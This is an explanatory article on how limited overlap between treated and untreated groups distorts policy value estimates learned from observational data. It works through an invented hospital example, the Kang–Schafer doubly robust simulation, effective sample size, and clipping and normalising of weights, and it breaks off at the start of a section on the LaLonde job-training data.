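# Limited overlap between treated and untreated groups, and how it misleads decision policies learned from past data

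## Learning a decision rule from past decisions

Policy learning from observational data uses records of past decisions to choose a rule for future ones. Each record holds what the decision-maker knew about a case, the option they chose and the outcome that followed. Hospitals, job centres, courts and websites build up such records in their ordinary work, and analysts use them when an experiment would cost too much or would be unethical. In medicine, for example, most people who have both HIV and hepatitis C could not enter the trials of the newer hepatitis C drugs, and Canada has no clear guideline on how to treat them. Langevin (2026), in *Policy Learning With Observational Data*, therefore learns a prescribing rule from the records of a Canadian patient cohort.

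Any rule learned from past decisions depends on predicting how a person would have fared under a treatment they did not get, which nobody can check in the individual case. The obvious way to make the prediction is to look at similar people who did get the treatment, but sometimes there are hardly any. Kallus (2019), in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*, calls this shortage limited overlap and attributes unwieldy estimates and poorly performing learned rules to it. The problem can get worse when the rule is applied to a population unlike the recorded one, because most of the new cases may be of the kind that has few comparisons in the records.

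### Potential outcomes and the behaviour policy

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same infection (the numbers here are invented). Doctors scored each patient's severity on arrival, then gave a drug to some patients but not others. The hospital recorded who recovered within thirty days.

| Severity | Patients | Treated | Share treated | Recovered, treated | Recovered, untreated |
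|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 10 | 0.02 | 8 of 10 | 441 of 490 |
| Moderate | 300 | 150 | 0.50 | 105 of 150 | 90 of 150 |
| Severe | 200 | 190 | 0.95 | 95 of 190 | 2 of 10 |

Among moderate patients, the recovery rate was ten percentage points higher for the treated than for the untreated, and among severe patients it was thirty points higher. A raw comparison still makes the drug look harmful, because the doctors had mostly given it to people who were likely to do badly anyway. Of the 350 treated patients, 59 per cent recovered, against 82 per cent of the 650 untreated.

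Covariates are the things a decision-maker knows about a case before deciding. The only covariate here is the severity score, x. The treatment, or action, is a, with a = 1 for the drug and a = 0 for no drug. Every patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, and the hospital observes only one of them. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) describes the same gap in online advertising, where a website's records show whether a visitor clicked on the advert it displayed but not whether they would have clicked on a different one.

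The behaviour policy is the rule or habit that chose the treatments in the past records, which here is the doctors' prescribing habit. The propensity is the probability, given the covariates, that the behaviour policy picks a particular treatment. The drug's propensity, e(x), is 0.02 for mild patients, 0.50 for moderate ones and 0.95 for severe ones. A website that picks adverts at random can log the exact propensities, but a hospital normally cannot, so the analyst has to estimate them from the records.

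### Unconfoundedness and overlap

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) formally sets out the two assumptions an analyst needs to estimate the drug's effect from the rows of the table. One is unconfoundedness, which requires (Y(0), Y(1)) to be independent of a given x. This means that among patients with the same severity score, knowing the doctor's choice would not help predict how a patient would do with or without the drug. The assumption fails if, for example, doctors withheld the drug from frail patients but frailty was never recorded. The 150 treated moderate patients would then tend to be less frail than the 150 untreated ones.

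Overlap requires 0 < e(x) < 1 at every relevant x, so that each treatment had some chance of being chosen there. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) explains that this allows untreated cases to supply the missing outcome for treated ones, and the reverse, without extrapolation. Strict overlap is stronger, requiring e(x) to lie between η and 1 − η everywhere for some fixed η above zero. D'Amour and colleagues explain that plain overlap is enough to determine a treatment's average effect if the supply of records is unlimited. However, the standard guarantees about how quickly an estimate approaches that effect need strict overlap, unless the analyst is prepared to make assumptions about the shape of the outcomes.

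The invented hospital satisfies strict overlap with η = 0.02, but the only evidence about the drug in mild cases comes from ten treated patients. The term "limited overlap" covers both this situation and outright failure, where some e(x) is exactly 0 or 1. How much overlap an analyst needs also depends on the question. To evaluate one particular rule, Dudík and colleagues require only that, for each kind of patient, the behaviour policy sometimes took the action that the rule would take. A rule that gives the drug only to severe patients can therefore be evaluated without any treated mild patients.

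With one covariate, an analyst can check overlap by counting cases, as in the table. With many, the analyst fits a model of the propensity and looks for estimates near 0 or 1. Comparing the averages and ranges of the covariates in the two groups is a common first step, but according to Oberst and colleagues in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019), it misses local regions of overlap. They want a readable description of where the groups overlap and of the study's limits, so that a user can tell whether a new case falls inside. If no treated patient appears in some part of the data, the chance of treatment there may have been zero or merely small, and it may be impossible to tell which from the records.

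In *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Ding calls unconfoundedness "fundamentally untestable without additional assumptions", because it equates the distribution of Y(1) among the untreated, which nobody has observed, with its distribution among the treated. More records of the same kind do not help. Ding describes indirect checks, such as looking at an outcome that the treatment should not affect. For example, observational studies had found that flu vaccination greatly reduced hospital admissions and deaths among elderly people. Jackson and colleagues (2006) looked at the weeks before the flu season, when the vaccine could do little, and found an even larger apparent benefit, which suggests that healthier people were more likely to choose vaccination.

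Other checks use additional data. Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, compare the treated–untreated difference in an observational study with the same difference in a randomised trial. A clear gap is evidence against unconfoundedness, but finding none supports it only to the extent that the samples were large enough to reveal one. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) uses records from several environments and assumes that treatment habits and outcomes vary independently from one environment to the next. Langevin considers unconfoundedness often unrealistic and instead assumes that it holds within groups of patients who share an unobserved state of health. This assumption may be easier to defend for a given disease, but the records cannot confirm it either.

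Analysts usually defend unconfoundedness by recording more covariates, hoping to capture whatever guided the doctors. But more covariates make overlap harder to achieve. D'Amour and colleagues observe that richer covariates come closer to predicting the treatment perfectly for at least some subgroups. They also prove that, as the number of covariates grows, strict overlap forces the average difference between treated and untreated means towards zero, unless the covariates are so strongly correlated that a few dimensions carry nearly all the variation. If the groups keep differing appreciably on each new, roughly independent measurement, strict overlap can still hold for any finite number of measurements, but only with an η that shrinks towards zero as the number grows. Ding gives the extreme case of a rule that treats everyone above a cut-off score and nobody below it. Unconfoundedness then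 holds automatically, because the score determines the treatment, but there is no overlap anywhere.

### Three estimates of a policy's value

A policy π assigns a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, to each covariate value. It chooses treatment a at covariate value x with probability π(a | x). The policy value V(π) is the average outcome if the policy were used in a stated population. If the recovery rates in the table are right, treating nobody at the hospital has a value of 67 per cent, treating everybody has a value of 71 per cent, and treating only moderate and severe patients has a value of 76 per cent.

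This is simple arithmetic with three severity groups, but with dozens of covariates almost every patient is unique, so the analyst needs an estimator. Here b(a | x) is the propensity of treatment a under the behaviour policy, so b(1 | x) = e(x), and m(x, a) is a fitted model of the average outcome at x under a. The sums run over the n recorded patients i and, where shown, over the treatments a.

The direct method fits the outcome model and averages its predictions for the treatments the policy would choose:

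V_DM(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) m(xᵢ, a)

Estimating a policy's value from an outcome model relies on the model being right wherever the policy would act. Suppose the analyst codes severity as 1, 2 and 3 and fits a straight line to the recoveries of the treated. Since 340 of the 350 treated patients were moderate or severe, they largely determine the line. It predicts a recovery rate of 88 per cent for treated mild patients, but the actual rate among the ten in the data was 80 per cent. The estimated value of treating everybody is then 74.6 per cent. Dudík and colleagues point out that analysts usually fit the model without regard to the policy under evaluation, so it may be accurate mainly in regions that do not matter to the policy.

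Inverse propensity weighting uses no outcome model. It takes the outcomes that occurred under treatments the policy would also have chosen, and divides each by the propensity of the treatment received:

V_IPW(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Inverse propensity weighting relies on correct propensities, which must be above zero for every action the policy would take. For the policy of treating everybody, the 8 recoveries among treated mild patients count as 8/0.02 = 400, the 105 among treated moderate patients as 105/0.5 = 210, and the 95 among treated severe patients as 95/0.95 = 100. The total is 710 out of 1,000, an estimated recovery rate of 71 per cent. Each treated mild patient represents 50 people, and weights that large make the estimate vary widely from one sample to the next.

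The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and corrects it with the weighted errors of the outcome model:

V_DR(π) = V_DM(π) + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ)

It needs only one of the outcome model and the propensities to be right. At the hospital, the weighted errors of the straight line come to −3.6 percentage points, which brings the estimate from 74.6 back to 71.0. Nearly all of the correction comes from the ten treated mild patients, so correcting the bad model depends on very few people. Setting m to zero everywhere turns the formula into inverse propensity weighting, and dropping the correction leaves the direct method. Dudík and colleagues acknowledge that in practice neither the outcome model nor the propensities are quite accurate, so they analyse how errors in each affect the result.

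### From evaluation to learning

Learning a policy means choosing the one with the highest estimated value from a class of policies. If any rule is acceptable, the analyst can fit an outcome model and pick the treatment with the best predicted outcome at each x. More often the class is restricted. Kallus mentions rules that must ignore ethnicity, even though the analyst needs it to adjust for confounding, and rules that must be simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree. Athey and Wager note in *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2021) that budgets and fairness requirements also restrict the class.

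A learned policy is judged by its regret, which is the value of the best policy in the class minus the value of the learned one. If the hospital treats everybody when it could have treated only moderate and severe patients, its regret is 76 − 71 = 5 percentage points. The learner picks the policy with the highest estimated value, so its regret cannot exceed the amount by which the best policy's value is underestimated plus the amount by which the learned policy's value is overestimated. Regret is therefore small if the estimates are accurate for every policy in the class at once, which is harder to achieve than accuracy for one policy fixed in advance.

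Athey and Wager show that, under regularity conditions that include well-behaved propensities, choosing the policy in a class Π that maximises the doubly robust estimate keeps regret to the order of √(VC(Π)/n). Here n is the number of records, and VC(Π), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how rich the class is. A richer class contains better policies, but it also makes it more likely that the chosen policy's estimate is too high by chance.

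Such luck is more likely when propensities are small. Suppose the drug's true recovery rate in mild patients is 80 per cent. There is still about a one in nine chance that all ten treated mild patients recover. The weighted estimate for treating everybody would then rise to 81 per cent, above the 76 per cent for leaving mild patients untreated, and the learner would give the drug to five hundred people who would be slightly worse off on average for taking it.

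### Small propensities and large density ratios

So far overlap has been a statement about doctors' choices. It is equally a statement about how different the treated and untreated groups look, and Bayes' rule connects the two. Let f(x) be the density of the covariates among all recorded patients, or with a coarse score simply the share of patients at x. Let f₁(x) and f₀(x) be the same thing among the treated and the untreated. Bayes' rule gives

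f₁(x) = e(x) f(x) / P(a = 1)  and  f₀(x) = (1 − e(x)) f(x) / P(a = 0)

Dividing one by the other removes f(x):

f₁(x) / f₀(x) = e(x) / (1 − e(x)) × P(a = 0) / P(a = 1)

The last factor is the same for every patient. At the hospital it is 650/350, or about 1.86. For severe patients the formula gives 19 × 1.86, or about 35. A direct count gives the same ratio, since severe patients make up 54 per cent of the treated and 1.5 per cent of the untreated. For mild patients the ratio is 0.038, so mild cases are about 26 times as common among the untreated.

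A density ratio measures how much more common a covariate value is in one group than in another, and weighting by it makes one group resemble the other. *Cross-Balancing for Data-Informed Design and Efficient Analysis of Observational Studies* (2025) uses this ratio to reweight untreated people so that they resemble the treated. The weight that makes the treated resemble all recorded patients is f(x)/f₁(x) = P(a = 1)/e(x), which is inverse propensity weighting up to a constant. This weight is large where the propensity e(x) is small. D'Amour and colleagues show that strict overlap with bound η is equivalent to fixed lower and upper limits on f₁(x)/f₀(x).

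### Two covariate shifts

Predicting potential outcomes can be seen as a case of covariate shift, a familiar problem in machine learning. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the covariates differs between the data used to fit a model and the data the model is applied to, while the relation of outcome to covariates and treatment stays the same. An analyst who wants to predict recovery with the drug can fit a model only on the treated, who are mostly severe and moderate cases, but must apply it to everyone, half of whom are mild cases. Lei and Candès state in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) that, under unconfoundedness, the treated sample and the population of interest have the same distribution of Y(1) given x and differ only in the distribution of x.

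Kallus uses the idea to explain why limited overlap hurts different methods in different ways. A parametric outcome model, such as the straight line above, extrapolates from regions with many treated patients to regions with few, where there is little data to correct it. A nonparametric model, which predicts from the nearest cases, has little local data to use in those regions. For weighting estimators, including the doubly robust one, the variance is driven by the ratio of the policy's probability to the propensity, which grows as overlap shrinks. Changing the method therefore changes the form of the error but does not supply the missing comparisons.

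The behaviour policy creates this shift between treatment groups within the records. In *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* (2016), Johansson and colleagues attribute the whole difference between the observed cases and the ones an analyst must predict to how treatments were assigned. A trial that gives everyone the same probability of treatment removes this difference.

A trial does not remove a shift between populations. Uehara, Kato and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, study a policy learned from recorded cases with covariate density p(x) and then used on a target population with density q(x). They use the ratio π(a | x)/b(a | x) to correct for the difference between the new policy π and the old policy b, and a separate ratio, r(x) = q(x)/p(x), to correct for the difference between the populations. If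 the old policy is known exactly, as in a trial, the first ratio can be computed directly, but r(x) must still be estimated from the covariates of both populations. They also warn that the literature uses "covariate shift" for either problem, which makes it easy to assume that correcting one also corrects the other.

Most of the theory assumes that the second problem does not arise. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, notes that the standard regret guarantees, including Athey and Wager's, apply to the population that generated the records. Mandal writes that in practice this is rarely the population on which the policy is used. Officials design a welfare programme in some counties and run it in others, and doctors apply a treatment rule learned from one group of patients to another group. For cases where the new population cannot be described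 in advance, Mandal proposes maximising the policy's worst-case value over all populations within a set distance of the recorded one.

A community clinic might be the next to use the hospital's rule. Suppose 80 per cent of its patients are mild, 15 per cent moderate and 5 per cent severe. If recovery rates at each severity stay the same, treating everybody there has a value of 77 per cent and treating nobody has a value of 82 per cent, which reverses their order at the hospital. Treating everybody except mild patients is still best, at 85 per cent, so the regret from treating everybody has risen from 5 points to 8. Mild cases are 1.6 times as common at the clinic as at the hospital, so in a weighted estimate the weight on each treated mild patient rises from 50 to 80. The policy's value now depends mostly on the drug's effect on mild patients, and the evidence on that effect still comes from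 ten people.

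## The Kang–Schafer simulation: how a few large weights dominate an estimate

A few heavily weighted records, like the ten treated mild patients at the invented hospital, can ruin an estimate even when the analyst's models look sound. The best-known demonstration is a simulation in Kang and Schafer's *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2007). In 2005, Bang and Robins had recommended doubly robust estimators for routine use because these estimators give the analyst two chances to be nearly right. Kang and Schafer tested the case where both models are slightly wrong, which they regard as more realistic.

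### Two slightly wrong models

The task is to estimate the average of an outcome y in a population where only about half the people respond to a survey. This has the same structure as estimating the value of treating everybody. Respondents correspond to treated patients, and the probability of responding is the propensity e. Each person has four independent covariates, z₁ to z₄, with standard normal distributions. The simulation generates outcomes and responses from them:

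y = 210 + 27.4z₁ + 13.7z₂ + 13.7z₃ + 13.7z₄ + ε

log(e / (1 − e)) = −z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 0.25z₃ − 0.1z₄

The noise ε has variance 1. The true average is 210, but respondents average 200 and nonrespondents 220. The analyst does not see the z's, only four transformed versions of them:

x₁ = exp(z₁/2)

x₂ = z₂ / (1 + exp(z₁)) + 10

x₃ = (z₁z₃/25 + 0.6)³

x₄ = (z₂ + z₄ + 20)²

The x's carry the same information as the z's, so unconfoundedness still holds. But an analyst would naturally fit a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the response on the x's, and both models would be wrong. The mistake is hard to notice. In one sample of 200 people, the outcome model explained 81 per cent of the variance among respondents, and the usual checks on the two models showed few signs of a problem. Each wrong model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the right one.

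Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples of 200 people and 1,000 samples of 1,000 people. The table gives the root mean squared error (the typical size of the error) for three estimators. "Regression" is the direct method.

| Estimator | Models | Error, n = 200 | Error, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Outcome model right | 2.48 | 1.17 |
| Regression | Outcome model wrong | 3.26 | 1.72 |
| Weighting | Propensities right | 3.86 | 1.81 |
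| Weighting | Propensities wrong | 8.35 | 12.10 |
| Doubly robust | Both right | 2.48 | 1.17 |
| Doubly robust | Only propensities right | 3.28 | 1.75 |
| Doubly robust | Only outcome model right | 2.48 | 1.49 |
| Doubly robust | Both wrong | 12.96 | 157.21 |

The doubly robust estimator did well as long as one of its models was right. When both were wrong, its error at the larger sample size was 157 in estimating an average of 210, which was worse than with less data. Most of that error came from a few terrible samples, but the estimator also did badly in ordinary ones. Its median absolute error was 5.32, against 1.15 for regression with the same wrong outcome model. Kang and Schafer also tried other doubly robust estimators, but none beat plain regression, which had an error of 1.72. One that used the weights to fit the regression had an error of 3.33, and one that added propensity categories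 to the regression had an error of 2.10.

### Where the two errors meet

The failure follows from the form of the doubly robust estimator's bias. Write m(x) for the true average outcome at x, and m̂(x) and ê(x) for the fitted outcome model and propensity. Treating the fitted models as fixed, the bias is the population average of

(m̂(x) − m(x)) × (1 − e(x)/ê(x))

If either model is right, one factor is zero everywhere and the bias disappears. If both are slightly wrong, the product can still be large, because the second factor is a relative error, which can be very large where the fitted propensity is much too low.

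In this simulation, the propensity model and the outcome model make their largest errors for the same people. The true log-odds of responding fall linearly with z₁, but the analyst's model has them fall linearly with x₁ = exp(z₁/2), which grows exponentially in z₁. The fitted propensity is therefore far too low for people with very high z₁. The outcome model is also linear in x₁ and tends to predict too high a value for these people.

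Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, reran the simulation and traced the worst estimates to single records. In one sample of 1,000, a respondent whose correct weight was 38.7 received an estimated weight of 17,068. The weighted error is divided by the sample size, so each unit of prediction error for that person moves the estimate by about 17 units. Regression alone gave an estimate of 205.78 in this sample, while Robins and colleagues report a doubly robust estimate of −2,213. A prediction about 140 units too high for that one person is enough to produce the difference.

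A larger sample is more likely to include someone like this, so more data can make the error worse. Such people also make the figure of 157 unreliable. In the rerun, the corresponding error was about 84, and removing two of the 1,000 samples cut the estimator's variance from 6,854 to 890. Robins and colleagues warn that 1,000 samples are too few to measure the variance of such a skewed estimator.

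### The dispute over regression

Robins and colleagues agreed that highly variable weights were to blame, and pointed out that Robins and Wang had warned about them in 2000. But they objected to the comparison with regression because they thought the example suited regression unusually well, through luck or "cherry-picking". To show this, they kept the simulated population but hid the respondents' outcomes and revealed the nonrespondents'. With both models wrong and 1,000 people, regression now had an error of 5.2, while the doubly robust estimators had errors between 3.0 and 3.4.

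Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Rejoinder*, denied choosing the example to favour regression. They had modelled it on a study of dieting and body mass among adolescent girls, and fixed in advance how well the covariates should predict the outcome and how far the propensities of the two groups should overlap. They had expected it to show the benefits of using two models. They explained that regression did well because its predictions were too low in the middle of the range and too high at the extremes, and these errors nearly cancelled among nonrespondents, leaving a bias of only −0.84.

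An analyst with real data cannot observe whether errors cancel among people whose outcomes are missing. Kang and Schafer reply that the analyst can sometimes find signs of trouble in the data. In another discussant's variant of the simulation, a plot of the regression errors against the fitted propensities showed a clear pattern, and adding a flexible function of the propensity to the regression fixed most of the problem. Robins and colleagues are less hopeful, because when weights vary greatly there are usually too few informative records to detect the misfit. They recommend either not estimating the population average or reporting how the answer changes across many models and estimators.

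### Effective sample size

A short calculation shows how unequal weights use up data. Let p(x) be the covariate density in the group whose outcomes the analyst has, and q(x) the density in the group it must represent. The weight is the density ratio r(x) = q(x)/p(x), and the weighted mean of n outcomes is

(1/n) Σᵢ r(xᵢ) yᵢ

Suppose each outcome is an average m(xᵢ) plus independent noise with variance σ². The noise then contributes the following variance to the weighted mean:

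(σ²/n) × E[r(x)²]

Here E averages over the group with density p. An unweighted mean of n outcomes has noise variance σ²/n, so the weighted mean is as noisy as an unweighted mean of

n_eff = n / E[r(x)²]

records. This is the effective sample size. The average of r(x) is always 1, so the average of its square is 1 plus the variance of the weights. With actual weights wᵢ, the analyst can estimate n_eff as (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

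At the hospital, the estimate for treating everybody gives each of the ten treated mild patients a weight of 50, each of the 150 treated moderate patients a weight of 2 and each of the 190 treated severe patients a weight of about 1.05. Its effective sample size is 39, although the hospital treated 350 people, because the ten mild patients account for 97 per cent of the sum of squared weights. The estimate for treating only moderate and severe patients uses the untreated mild patients instead, and its effective sample size is 757. A learner comparing these two policies therefore compares a very noisy estimate with a precise one, even though both come from the same 1,000 records. At the community clinic, where mild cases are more common, the effective sample size for treating everybody is only 16.

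In the Kang–Schafer simulation, the same formula helps distinguish poor overlap from errors in the fitted propensity model. With the true propensities, the 500 or so respondents in a sample of 1,000 have an effective sample size of about 340, so overlap is reasonably good. With the fitted propensities, in the sample with the weight of 17,068, one person holds nearly all the weight and the effective sample size is close to 1. The fitted model caused most of the problem by making overlap look far worse than it was.

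### Two normal distributions

Correct weights can also fail, if the two groups are far enough apart. Suppose a single covariate has a standard normal distribution in the group with known outcomes, and a normal distribution with the same variance but a mean d standard deviations higher in the group to be represented. The density ratio is

r(x) = exp(dx − d²/2)

The average of exp(2dx) over a standard normal x is exp(2d²), so

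E[r(x)²] = exp(−d²) × exp(2d²) = exp(d²)

The effective sample size is therefore n × exp(−d²).

| Difference between groups, d | Effective size of 10,000 records |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 183 |
| 3 | 1 |

At d = 3, half of the untreated group lies above x = 3, where only 13 or 14 of the 10,000 treated records are likely to fall. Weighting treated records to represent the whole population is easier than weighting them to represent only the untreated, because the treated are already part of the population. If half of all people are treated and d = 2, 10,000 treated records have an effective size of 694 for the population average, compared with 183 for the untreated average.

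The observed weights can make the problem look less severe than it is. Most of the average of r(x)² comes from values of x around 2d. For d = 3, that is six standard deviations from the centre of the weighted group, where only about one record in a billion falls. Nearly every sample lacks such records, so its weights look moderate and the effective sample size computed from them is too high. Robins and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they used the correct propensity model. In most samples the weighted estimate was somewhat below the true average, and in a few it was far above.

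Differences in spread can do more harm than differences in average. Let the weighted group have variance s² and the group to be represented variance t². The average of r(x)² is the integral of q(x)²/p(x), and far from the centre the integrand behaves like

exp(−x²/t² + x²/(2s²))

This shrinks only if t² is less than 2s². If the group to be represented has at least twice the variance of the weighted group, the integral and the variance of the weighted mean are both infinite. This happens even though overlap holds everywhere, since both densities are positive at every x. The average of r(x)² can stay small until the variance ratio is close to 2. When the means are equal, it is only 2.3 at a ratio of 1.9, but it is infinite at 2.

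Xu, Wang and Nguyen (2026), in *Stable Causal Estimation with Optimal Transport*, give an example with an untreated group centred at −10 with variance 4, and a treated group centred at 10 with variance 25. At x = 30 the density ratio of treated to untreated is about 10⁸³. Weighting the untreated to represent the treated has infinite variance. Weighting the treated to represent the untreated has finite variance, but the average squared weight is about 11,000, so 10,000 records would have an effective sample size of about one. Xu and colleagues propose avoiding density ratios by moving the covariates of one group onto those of the other and predicting outcomes at the new positions. This method relies on an outcome model in the regions where data are scarce.

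### Many small differences

Records usually contain many covariates, and small differences between the groups add up. If the covariates are independent, the density ratio r(x) is the product of one ratio per covariate, and the average of r(x)² is the product of the averages of their squares. With k normal covariates that each differ by δ standard deviations, that average is exp(kδ²). Sixteen covariates that each differ by half a standard deviation give exp(4), the same as one covariate that differs by two, so 10,000 records again have an effective size of 183. With 36 such covariates, the effective size is about 1.

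An analyst who plotted the covariates one at a time would probably not be alarmed, because two normal curves half a standard deviation apart share about 80 per cent of their area. The effective size also depends on how correlated the covariates are. If all sixteen were copies of one another, they would reduce it only as much as a single covariate would, to 7,788.

Strict overlap bounds the density ratio, and so also caps the average of its square, whatever the shape of the distributions. If half of the people are treated and every propensity lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the ratio lies between 1/9 and 9, and its average square cannot exceed 8.1 however many covariates there are. D'Amour and colleagues derive their limit on the differences between group means from this cap. For k covariates that are uncorrelated and have variance 1 within each group, the average difference can be at most 2.67/√k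 standard deviations. This limit is 0.27 with 100 covariates, and it falls below 0.5 with more than 28.

They also show that under strict overlap with bound η, no classifier can predict the treatment from the covariates with accuracy above 1 − η. If a model correctly predicts the treatment of new patients 95 per cent of the time, some propensities must be at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. When the covariates are normally distributed, any difference between the two groups' distributions violates strict overlap, even with a single covariate.

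### Slow convergence and misleading intervals

A confidence interval may not correctly show how uncertain a noisy estimate is when overlap is limited. The usual 95 per cent interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the estimate being roughly normally distributed around the true value. According to Rothe (2015), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for Average Treatment Effects under Limited Overlap*, Khan and Tamer showed in 2010 that this justification can fail when propensities come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Estimates may then approach the true value more slowly than the usual rate of 1/√n.

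Ma, Sasaki and Wang (2024), in *Testing Limited Overlap*, identify the average of 1/e(x) over the population as the quantity to check. Multiplied by the share of people treated, it equals the average squared density ratio for reweighting the treated group to represent everyone. If it is infinite, the usual normal approximation for inverse propensity weighting breaks down. This can happen even when overlap holds, for example when propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If small propensities are more common still, with the share of people below t shrinking only like √t, the error of a weighted mean generally falls like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of records. Halving the error then requires eight times as many records instead of the usual four.

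Ma and colleagues also provide a test of the hypothesis that the average is infinite. The test uses the relative sizes of the smallest propensities, and as few as ten of them can be enough. Rejecting the hypothesis suggests that ordinary intervals are safe. The test requires the fitted propensities to be accurate in relative terms even at the extremes, and the wrong model in the Kang–Schafer simulation fails this condition. In the worst sample, the true propensity of the critical record was about 440 times the fitted one.

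Confidence intervals can mislead even when strict overlap holds. Rothe shows that the accuracy of an interval's stated coverage depends on the number of records in the smallest groups defined by covariates and treatment, and that a large total sample does not make up for a small group. He describes standard intervals under limited overlap as "too short" even though they are typically wide.

In the hospital example, the estimate of 71 per cent for treating everybody has an interval from about 58 to 84. If all ten treated mild patients happen to recover, the estimate rises to 81 per cent. Since all ten had the same outcome, their estimated variance is zero, and the standard error reflects only the moderate and severe patients. The interval narrows to 78.4 to 83.6, which would make the hospital more confident even though the estimate is further off and the interval misses the true value.

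Rothe proposes replacing 1.96 with a larger number that depends on the size of the smallest groups. In his more cautious version, a smallest group of ten gives 2.26. The interval can be six and a half times as long as the usual one in extreme cases, but he reports that increases of 10 to 30 per cent are more typical. The method assumes outcomes with a roughly bell-shaped distribution. It would not help when all ten patients recover, because that group's estimated variance is then zero and stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

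However, large weights do not always lead to poor coverage. In *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data*, Naimi, Jin and colleagues (June 2026) ran a stress test with simulated studies of 500 people. They gradually strengthened one covariate's influence on treatment while keeping the true effect constant, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. Unlike Kang and Schafer, they included the correct models among those the analyst could choose.

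| Measure | Best overlap | Worst overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a propensity below 0.05 or above 0.95 | 1.8% | 29.9% |
| Average largest weight | about 15 | 105 |
| Error of the doubly robust estimator | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Average standard error divided by actual spread | 0.99 | 0.71 |

At the worst setting, the standard errors were on average much too small, yet the doubly robust intervals still contained the true effect 94 to 95 per cent of the time. Naimi and colleagues explain that the samples with the largest errors also had the largest standard errors. The opposite happened at the hospital, where a lucky run of recoveries made the estimate look more certain than it was. Another doubly robust method, targeted maximum likelihood estimation, uses the propensities to adjust the outcome model's predictions before averaging them. Its error at the worst setting was smaller, at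 0.20, but its intervals contained the true effect only 88.7 per cent of the time.

### Normalising and clipping

Analysts often respond to large weights by using an estimator that varies less but has some bias. One way is to normalise, which means dividing the weighted sum by the total of the weights instead of by the number of people. The two totals agree on average when the weights are right, but they can differ greatly in a single sample. Without normalising, one recovered patient with a weight of 17,000 in a sample of 1,000 would produce an estimated recovery rate above 1,700 per cent. A normalised estimate always lies between the smallest and largest observed outcomes. Robins and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator can guarantee this when the outcome has only two possible values, such as recovery or no recovery. They argue that when weights vary a great deal, staying within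 the possible range matters more than being unbiased.

In their rerun with both models wrong and 1,000 people, normalising the weights reduced the error of weighting from about 204 to 11.5. The "weighting" rows in the earlier table already use normalised weights. Normalising the correction term of the doubly robust estimator reduced its error from 84 to 14. But when they reversed the roles of respondents and nonrespondents, normalising increased the error of weighting from 2.5 to 4.0. Normalising leaves the effective sample size unchanged, so if one person holds 95 per cent of the total weight, the normalised estimate is still close to that person's outcome.

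Clipping raises every propensity below a chosen floor to that floor, which limits how large the weights can get. With a floor of 0.05 at the hospital, the weight of each treated mild patient falls from 50 to 20, and the effective sample size for treating everybody rises from 39 to 102. But mild patients, who are half of all patients, now make up only 29 per cent of the total weight, so the estimated recovery rate after normalising falls from 71 per cent to 67.1. If the recovery rates in the records are the true ones, clipping lowers the standard error from 6.5 to 4.1 percentage points but adds a bias of −3.9 points, and the overall error falls slightly, from 6.5 points to 5.6.

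A fixed floor that helps in a small study can increase the error in a large one, because more data reduce the standard error but not the bias from clipping. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the standard error would be 2.0 points without clipping and 1.3 with it. The bias from clipping would still be −3.9 points, so the overall error would be about twice as large as without clipping. The clipped interval would run from about 64.6 to 69.7 and miss the true value.

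For a doubly robust estimator, clipping gives the outcome model more influence where treated cases are rare. At the hospital, the full correction lowered the straight-line model's estimate for treating everybody from 74.6 per cent to 71.0. With the same floor of 0.05, the estimate falls only to 73.3, because the ten mild patients no longer have enough weight to correct the model's error. Trimming, which removes people with extreme propensities, avoids these large weights but changes the population that the estimate describes. Kang and Schafer also caution that the respondents with the lowest propensities are the most informative about nonrespondents, because they are the most similar to them.

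*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (Ma and Namkoong, 2025) simulates this trade-off with known propensities, so errors in a propensity model play no part. Without a limit on the weights, the doubly robust intervals became very wide. When Ma and Namkoong instead chose whichever threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 gave the shortest interval, the interval drifted away from the true effect as the region of poor overlap grew. They suggest using ordinary intervals only where overlap is good. Where it is poor, they assume a limit on how quickly outcomes can change with the covariates, and work out the largest and smallest effects consistent with that limit. They then relax the limit until the study's conclusion no longer holds. The analyst can compare the limit at that point with how quickly outcomes change where there are enough data, and judge how much the conclusion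 depends on extrapolation.

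## The LaLonde job-training data: how outcome models fail outside their data

An analyst can avoid large weights by relying on an outcome model alone. Where comparable people are scarce, the model then predicts from less similar people, and the analyst cannot check the predictions using ordinary records. One set of job-training records from the 1970s does allow a check, because a randomised trial had measured the effect of the training. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, LaLonde (1986) replaced the trial's control group with survey respondents and tested whether standard methods could still recover the trial's result.

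### Survey respondents in place of controls

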